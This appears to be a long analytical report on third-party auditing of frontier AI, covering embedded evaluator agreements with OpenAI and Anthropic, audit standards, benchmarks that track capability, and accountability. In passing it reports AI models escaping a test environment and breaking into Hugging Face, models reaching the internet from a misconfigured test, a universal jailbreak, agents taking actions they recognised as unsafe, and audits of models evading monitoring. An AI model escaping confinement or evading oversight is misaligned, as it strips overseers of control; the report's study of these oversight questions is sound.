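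These restrictions loosen with time. One excerpt exempts research on the public version of a model and lifts secrecy from most other information after two years, except trade secrets. METR likewise said it was free to publish any part of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. An assessor could therefore repeat a worrying test on the released model and publish the result without permission, if the danger was still there and the test didn't need special access, but the public would already be using the model by then.

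A developer also controls its own summary of the outside tests. This usually appears in the system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and safety. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves it room to omit some.

OpenAI stated that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but the hope of further work may still influence assessors. For that reason, it matters that METR has refused payment for some assessments. METR told CNBC that it took no money from OpenAI for investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into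 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

AISI's work on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that limited access can undermine an audit even when the auditor is independent. AISI is a government body that does not depend on OpenAI for its budget, and OpenAI cannot dismiss its staff. Its testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this for the launch version. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final configuration.

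OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI tested them, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to know whether the change worked. Transformer accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust but objects that nobody outside the company's control could confirm this. The OpenAI playbook mentions that OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests AISI used to test its jailbreak. This made little difference because the safeguards failed on those requests, but if they had held, readers would have had reason to question OpenAI's choice of requests.

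### From a pledge to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company and see far more than they could by querying a finished model. He pledged to give them employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Financial Express, Amodei also argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control by the company.

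Anthropic's first arrangement does better on some of the five questions than on others. The company announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic chose the firm and pays it directly. According to CNBC, Anthropic justified this by saying the work was urgent, acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funds.

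A large consulting firm may want to sell other services to a client it audits. Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known warning, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. That case is a reason for Anthropic and Accenture to publish what other business they do together, though it is not evidence against Accenture.

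By then, OpenAI had already tried embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

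Auditors' access also depends on how much time they have. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers had six days on site in total for the Hugging Face investigation. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research published its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's statement gives the main terms for METR and Goodfire, and the blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

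| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months; access only to agreed models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets priorities within that run; OpenAI admits that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
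| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

OpenAI is offering outside assessors more access than they had before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and partly trained versions of models. The assessors can therefore look for problems that would never show up in a few days of questioning a finished model.

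The assessors still have far less access than an employee. Thezvi notes that they cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to some of its staff, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the magazine describes largely match those in other accounts. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and it and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

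Goodfire's agreement looks more like consulting than auditing, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers debug and improve their models. Thezvi relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but a possible sale raises the question about future employment for a whole company, because an assessor that might later accept such an offer has reason to stay on good terms with the bidder.

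### The companies' reasons for keeping control

Some of these limits, such as escorts and company laptops, are a reasonable response to security risks. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators who work on site could carry secrets to rivals. An assessor with weak security may also cause the harm it is testing for. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside testers, had misconfigured a hacking test meant to be isolated from the internet, and that the models had been able to get online.

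Letting developers review a report before publication also has a legitimate purpose. METR called it "very reasonable" for them to check that the report does not accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property. If assessors could publish anything they saw, companies would show them less.

Advice from a company on how to test its own models is harder to judge. OpenAI's playbook asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool, and to report how they tried to get the model's best performance. Much of this works against the company's immediate interest, because a better set-up tends to reveal more of a model's dangerous abilities. The playbook also warns that a test of safeguards can overstate a problem if the attacker's budget is too large. That is true, but a developer has an obvious interest in how large a budget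 evaluators allow.

Security explains why a company would restrict where assessors work and what they take out of the building. It is a much weaker reason for choosing which employees the assessors may interview, and it does not justify changing their conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

By October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. A company spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up or to engage with third parties. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

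Both explanations could describe the same conduct, since a message to an evaluator may also break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rule to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

Assessors who spend six weeks in a large company rely on employees to tell them which records matter and which failures never reached a report. If employees conclude that they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, they will tell the assessors less, even if OpenAI had good grounds in these three cases. Thezvi makes this point, and reports that all three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The researchers have a personal stake in the dispute, but they also saw some of the negotiations from inside. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were haggling over small improvements in access, although Altman had already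 promised access like an employee's.

### Whether an unwelcome finding could be published

Blocking an audit report does different damage from rewriting it. If a company can block the good auditor's failing reports but can't alter any report, a published pass still means what it did before. But blocking hides failures from people who didn't know about the audit, because they won't notice that a report is missing. People who did know can infer that the audit found a failure.

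If the company cannot block reports but can get half of the failing ones reworded to read as passes, unsafe systems appear to pass 60% of the time instead of 20%, and safe ones 97.5% instead of 95%. A buyer who starts with even odds that a system is safe can then be only 62% confident after seeing a pass, instead of 83%. The published text doesn't show why a pass has become weaker evidence.

The two most important terms are therefore that the company has no say over the conclusions, and that the assessor is free to say that an assessment took place and what the company withheld. The July pilot lacked the second term. METR and Redwood did publish several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, so unwelcome findings could be published, but readers could not tell whether the summary left out a worse one.

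Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the strongest of the published ones on this point. As thezvi quotes it, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot. It has also promised two reports, so readers will notice if one is missing.

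Apollo could therefore publish a sentence such as "we found evidence that models tried to evade monitoring, and OpenAI asked us to withhold it", and readers would learn a good deal from it. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, OpenAI may refuse access on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI's promise not to hide information for being unfavourable is hard to enforce when OpenAI also decides what counts as a security risk. Apollo also cannot report problems that these limits keep it from suspecting.

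Transluce has less freedom in one important respect. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model that only OpenAI's staff use, it can tell the company but not the public. METR's June evaluation falls between the two, because OpenAI could have blocked METR's conclusions but METR could disclose that OpenAI had this power.

An assessor that cannot reach a sound conclusion can decline to give one. Apollo Research "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its list of assessments. Declining does not show that the model is unsafe, but it is a useful right for any assessor to keep because it prevents anyone from citing the assessor's involvement as a pass.

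### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the terms of the auditor's contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. The security case for hiding a contract's rules on payment and approval is poor, because they reveal nothing about how a model works. Many people wrote the proposal, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those staff would gain from a larger and better-funded profession, although some of the proposal's other recommendations would restrict their careers.

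An investor writing in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the company, settle disputes over what the public version of a report leaves out. The report would record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any material disagreement. The company could still correct errors and supply more evidence. This would make promises like the one OpenAI made to Apollo somewhat easier to enforce, but it would also slow publication and give one more person access to dangerous details.

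Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors so that companies no longer choose and pay their own. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company as of mid-2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start it.

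Contributions that are small for the companies would be large for the assessors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, according to CNBC, after receiving $13.6 million in all of 2024. But someone must still choose the assessors, and pooling gives that power to the fund's managers. If companies can stop contributing at any time, assessors will depend on the industry as a whole instead of on one firm, and may be reluctant to publish anything that embarrasses all the contributors. A compulsory levy would be safer, but only a government can impose one. Some lawmakers would go further and license private auditors.

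Philanthropy and public money already pay for some of this work. But Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable to support the field, and METR's good year does not show that they were wrong. Public funding leaves assessors exposed to changes of government. Neither gives assessors access to a company, as AISI found with GPT-5.5.

Assigning auditors, as the Gujarat experiment did, would stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. But with so few qualified assessors, a random draw could easily assign a specialist in deception to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A more practical version would let an outside body choose from those with the right skills, and let the company object to a particular assessor only on stated security grounds. Gujarat's back-checks, in which a second team repeats the work, would also require stored records from the first team. Back-checking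 every assessment could nearly double the cost. Repeating only a random sample would cost less and still give each assessor a reason to do the work properly.

Rotating assessors limits how comfortable one can become with a client. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it and point to similar rules for the auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom. But rotation also loses what an assessor has learned about the client. Apollo's pilot builds on earlier joint research with OpenAI, which may make Apollo's staff more sympathetic to the company but also better at knowing where to look for problems. A newcomer might spend much of a six-week assessment learning how OpenAI's systems fit together.

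Employees and assessors also need a safe way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected reporting channel for assessors and sanctions against companies that retaliate. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests that this protection should also cover a company's own staff, and that clear written rules should set out what they may tell an assessor. Companies would have to accept that some confidential information will reach assessors without a manager's approval.

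Cooling-off periods would require people to wait before moving between AI companies and the organisations that audit them. Brundage and colleagues recommend them in both directions. The wait would make it less likely that an assessor goes easy on a future employer, or that a former employee judges work they helped to produce. But much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and someone who left one to become an assessor would have to do other work during the waiting period, or at least assess other firms. A rule that barred people only from assessing their own recent or prospective employer, and made them disclose any shares they hold, would exclude fewer people than a general ban, which matters while the field is this small.

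## Genuine audits against empty or misdirected standards

Pooled funding and cooling-off periods give an assessor good reasons to be honest, but they don't change the criteria the assessor applies. An auditor whom nobody can bribe, dismiss or censor will still pass a dangerous system if the standard covers something other than the danger, and the resulting certificate will be hollow.

Some standards have the auditor examine an organisation's paperwork instead of its AI system. Others require tests of the system, but the tests measure a poor proxy for safety. Both flaws can arise when the firms that have to meet a standard write much of it, because they can leave out whatever they would fail. Industry authorship doesn't necessarily make a standard bad, however.

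### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates.

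The certifier checks these arrangements, not any particular model. As CEPA's article points out, the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. It may not cover the whole company either. AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations, so a buyer needs to check that the certificate covers the product they want.

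Suppose a company lists help with weapons among its chatbot's risks, puts a manager in charge of that risk, reviews the figures every month and records its response to each incident. Its chatbot still gives useful help to one in ten people who ask for it. The company has done everything on Bologa's list. An auditor might question why managers tolerate that rate, but the list sets no maximum. A competitor whose chatbot helps one person in ten thousand could show the auditor very similar records. The two companies would be about equally likely to pass on this risk, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

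Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these certifiers, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to IEC (2025), the new requirements help certifiers demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability". BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement from the Estonian standards body EVS, names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI is especially hard to audit.

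These rules came 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the earliest certificates predate them. In January 2026, BSI became the first certifier accredited under the ISO/IEC 42001 scheme run by the United Kingdom's accreditation service.

ISO/IEC 42006 should help with careless or unqualified certifiers. A certifier who understands AI is more likely to notice that a company copied its risk assessment from a template, or that staff ignore the policy on releasing models. But even the best certifier checks the company against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on how often a chatbot may help someone build a weapon.

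### The case for certifying organisations

There are good reasons to certify an organisation instead of a model. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Participants noted that language models change constantly, so a certificate for one might soon lose its value. Certifying the organisation may be more useful, because its procedures also apply to the next version. Organisational failures can also cause accidents directly. Boeing's 737 MAX software went into service without adequate review, and a large part of a management system's purpose is to ensure that such reviews happen.

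Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can add that it never claimed to certify products. Its scope statement, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), supports this by describing the document as intended to "help" an organisation develop, provide or use AI responsibly. The sales material makes stronger claims. ISO (2023) describes the standard as "ensuring responsible development and use of AI systems", and BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* mentions reassuring stakeholders that systems "are being developed responsibly". A customer who reads only the sales material could easily expect a safe product.

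The defence is right about the standard's purpose. The certificate gives weak assurance about how a company works, and becomes hollow when a salesperson offers it as proof that a model is safe. Whether certified companies cause less harm is a separate question. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, are mildly encouraging, but answering it well for AI would require comparing incidents at similar certified and uncertified companies.

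### Five audits of DNA software

Requiring auditors to test the product does not solve the problem if the standard lets them choose easy tests. ASB 018, the American standard for software that interprets DNA evidence, requires testing, and Jin and colleagues examined how much a laboratory could leave out and still comply.

The five audit reports studied came from a voluntary public repository, and all concern the program STRmix. Two are from New York City's medical examiner, and the others are from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach sheriff's office and the Maryland State Police. Together the reports run to more than 280 pages.

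The first author listed every relevant requirement that used the word "shall" and generally read ambiguous wording as permissively as possible. For example, laboratories must evaluate whether their test samples suit the software's intended use, and a report satisfied this requirement if it claimed anywhere that the samples did. Under this reading, all five reports complied. The researchers then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what a good audit was supposed to achieve, and compared this with what the laboratories had done.

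One of the most serious gaps concerned the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. The analyst makes this estimate before running the software, and a wrong one can badly distort the result. In New York's later audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of those cases the software missed a person whose DNA was there. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know, so their results show how the software performs under better conditions than those in casework.

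The laboratories also rarely set a clear pass mark. In Maryland's tests the false-positive rate reached 1.3% and the false-negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". A false positive can link an innocent person to a crime scene. New York's earlier report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The laboratories did not use the errors they found in any of the five audits to limit the kinds of DNA sample analysts could use the software on. The courts in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* had relied on such limits.

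Some of the tests were also very small. To check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, Maryland used one sample containing DNA from four people, while New York's later audit used eight samples, each with DNA from two to five people. All the laboratories tested accuracy only on DNA from a single person, which is among the easiest kinds to interpret, although the standard also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable.

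The standard's wording allowed these omissions. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to evaluate what the analyst enters. A laboratory can meet both requirements by measuring accuracy with perfect inputs and separately noting whether the output rises or falls when the inputs change, without ever finding out how often analysts' mistakes produce wrong answers. Its test samples must represent the range of samples it intends to analyse, but it doesn't have to state that range, so outsiders can't check whether they do.

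The study shows what the standard allows, but an accreditor might read the requirements more strictly and not accept all five audits. Only Maryland's report claims compliance, and three of the others predate the standard. There are probably about 100 such audits in the United States, so the five studied, which were published voluntarily, may not be typical. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, and their experience influenced which problems the team looked for.

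The three early audits still matter because, if laboratories could meet the standard before it was published, it may have given existing practice a new credential without improving it. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task and the minimum work required, and that people outside the laboratories, such as defence lawyers, help write them. Laboratories with different caseloads need some flexibility, which a standard can allow by having each laboratory state its own pass mark and range of samples before testing.

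### Benchmarks that measure capability

The Palm Beach and Maryland audits used accuracy with perfect inputs as a proxy for accuracy in casework. AI models are usually tested with benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks that produce a score, and some safety benchmarks have a similar fault because their scores largely reflect a model's general capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a different work from the 2026 paper with almost the same title, measured how common this is. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation among the models. A model's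 capability score is its position along it:

capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight that the analysis gives that benchmark.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, this is

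ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A ρ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
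|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists known tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
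| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety.

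A high correlation means that a higher score is poor evidence of any work aimed specifically at safety. The benchmark may still have value, because more capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions, which is good for their users. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have one.

As models become more capable, they become safer in some ways and more dangerous in others, so a certification scheme that tests only for the improvements can mislead. Suppose a standard required only high scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA. More capable models would be more likely to pass, and the WMDP results suggest that they would also have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. If nobody tested for that knowledge or for safeguards against its use, a pass could be slight evidence that the model posed a greater weapons risk.

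The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time has zero calibration error and a second term of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time also has zero calibration error, but its second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The more accurate model gets a much better score even though both are equally well calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy in chat models, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

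Warnings from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. One part of the bias benchmark BBQ exists only as a comparison for the questions that test for bias, and its scores have a correlation of 0.77 with model capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have nevertheless used this part as a safety measure.

### Later work on safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline measure, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

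F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with usable results had a lower F1 score than a program that never reads the records, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A standard that required an F1 of 0.69 would pass that program and fail all five models.

Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and bases the safety score on how little of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to help but fails can score as well as one that refuses. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A buyer who relied on a single benchmark might therefore rank this model first or last, depending on which one they used.

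Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about correlations. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless records (ρ = −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (ρ = 0.02). Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is still not many, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory. Their results do support AgentHarm for a narrow purpose. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores still agreed fairly well with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (ρ = 0.72), though the uncertainty was large.

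*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, likewise found that the choice of benchmark can produce contradictory rankings. It also notes that in several benchmarks agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A test of whether a model can tell right from wrong is therefore a poor measure of how it acts.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for well-known risks. Only 34% state which risks they leave out. Most reduce safety to a pass-fail rate, and only 36 distinguish harms by severity, so in the rest a rude joke could count the same as instructions for a poison.

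A pass-fail rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hateful or toxic requests are also almost three times as common. By this calculation, the model would fail to refuse about one self-harm request per 91,000 user requests of all kinds, and about one hateful or toxic request per 15,000. The estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test ones, but it is closer to what a regulator needs than a refusal rate alone.

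### Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act

A poor standard can do more damage when the law relies on it. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards drafted by two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their approach meets the requirements.

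Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that the standards organisations missed their August 2025 deadline, and that the Commission responded by proposing to postpone parts of the Act. Some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems now start in 2027 and 2028. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC published the first standard designed to support the Act. The Commission had not recognised it when CEPA's article appeared, so following it did not yet bring the presumption of conformity.

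This first standard covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it is tied to specific legal duties, but it too is mainly about how a company works. Recognition would not create a presumption that a system is accurate or that people can oversee it properly, unless the standard also covers those requirements.

### Who writes the standards

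Participating in standard-setting takes a lot of time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on it for large technology companies with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, and some interviewees said that large companies gain influence over several votes by placing experts on several countries' national committees.

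These are the impressions of people involved in international standards, and few public records could confirm them. They still matter for the AI Act because many of the European standards derive from ISO/IEC ones. The influence is also uneven, since interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal bodies and preferred faster-moving groups that produce similar documents.

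The backgrounds of a standard's writers can affect it even if nobody acts in bad faith. Standards committees are used to settling technical disagreements, and one ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy. That makes bias easier to measure but leaves out much of the dispute over what fair treatment is. Under the American "four-fifths" guideline, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. An interviewee said that a system following this guideline would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom.

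Until official standards exist, companies may end up setting them by default. Just Security's article gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud, with no published limit on how many innocent people the system may flag. The agency or its supplier writes down what it considers acceptable. When the system harms someone, a court may have little else to use as a benchmark, and the company's document begins to define what the law requires.

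This is a prediction about what courts will do, and a judge could decide that the company's figure was too lenient. The article's main historical case shows only that the lack of a standard can be harmful. The Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring system wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, and there was no published error limit that might have forced an earlier correction.

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes a similar shift in the United States. A standard in the usual sense is technical and rests on agreement among experts, often with approval from a recognised body. Companies and officials often describe AI evaluations as if they had this status, although AI companies design many of these evaluations and use the results in marketing. A company can therefore choose a test, publish a good score, and have policymakers treat the test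 as a neutral measure.

### Whether regulators could write the standards alone

The best defence of industry's role is that regulators don't know enough to do without it. Companies understand how their systems work and fail, and Roberts and Ziosi point out that governments commonly rely on standards bodies for technical expertise that they would otherwise have to recreate. Just Security's article criticises companies' influence but accepts much of this. It reports that few people know both law and computer science well, and that standards bodies often have too little money for the task.

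Regulators have written technical requirements before. In 1978 American federal agencies published detailed guidelines on how employers should test whether a hiring exam is discriminatory, including how to compare pass rates between groups and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. But the agencies had paper-and-pencil tests in mind, and neither they nor Congress has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools. This suggests that regulators can acquire the expertise for a fairly stable technology but may struggle to keep up when the technology is changing.

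Standards bodies are also slow, taking 18 to 36 months to produce an ISO standard, which is longer than many AI models stay in use. Roberts and Ziosi therefore propose that these bodies write general management standards and leave detailed test methods to faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. This would make the standards more current, but companies would have even more control over any test that an industry consortium writes. Government institutes such as AISI are better candidates because they have technical staff and no model to sell, but their links with the standards bodies appear weak.

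Standards bodies need companies' knowledge, which is a good reason to consult companies but not to let them decide what counts as a pass. Just Security's article proposes a useful test of any rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. ASB 018 does badly on this test because a laboratory can comply without stating what performance would be unacceptable. Yet its publisher had to follow national rules on openness, balance and preventing any one interest from dominating, so keeping companies from controlling the process is not enough. Before publishing a standard, its drafters could also look for the least work that would satisfy each requirement, much as Jin and colleagues did afterwards.

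Even carefully drafted standards will miss dangers that nobody has thought of. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) distinguishes conformity assessments, which check compliance with set requirements, from audits in which researchers, journalists and civil-society groups look for harm. These auditors can investigate any problem they find, whether or not a standard mentions it. But they need access to the system, and the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to a company's data or models.

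## Accountability and what follows a bad finding

An auditor with full access, a demanding standard and no ties to the company may find a serious danger, and the company may still release the system. Preventing this takes accountability, which means that someone can and does impose consequences on the company for what the auditor found, and on the auditor for a false report.

If companies don't have to act on a bad finding, even an excellent audit may protect hardly anyone. The good auditor from the earlier example fails 80 out of every 100 unsafe systems. If companies withdraw only one in twenty of the systems that fail, four unsafe systems leave the market and 96 stay. A much worse auditor, who fails only 20 of the 100, would do more good if companies had to withdraw every failed system, because only 80 would stay. Buyers could also penalize companies by refusing systems with bad reports,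 but they would need to see the reports.

If an auditor isn't accountable for its findings, readers can rely only on its character. An independent auditor may still reach the right verdict, but the audit is hollow if the company can ignore that verdict.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five days to evaluate its Astra model and got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed the shortfall, so readers could discount the results accordingly, but nobody could make OpenAI allow the full 20 days.

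### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the requirement. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

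The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

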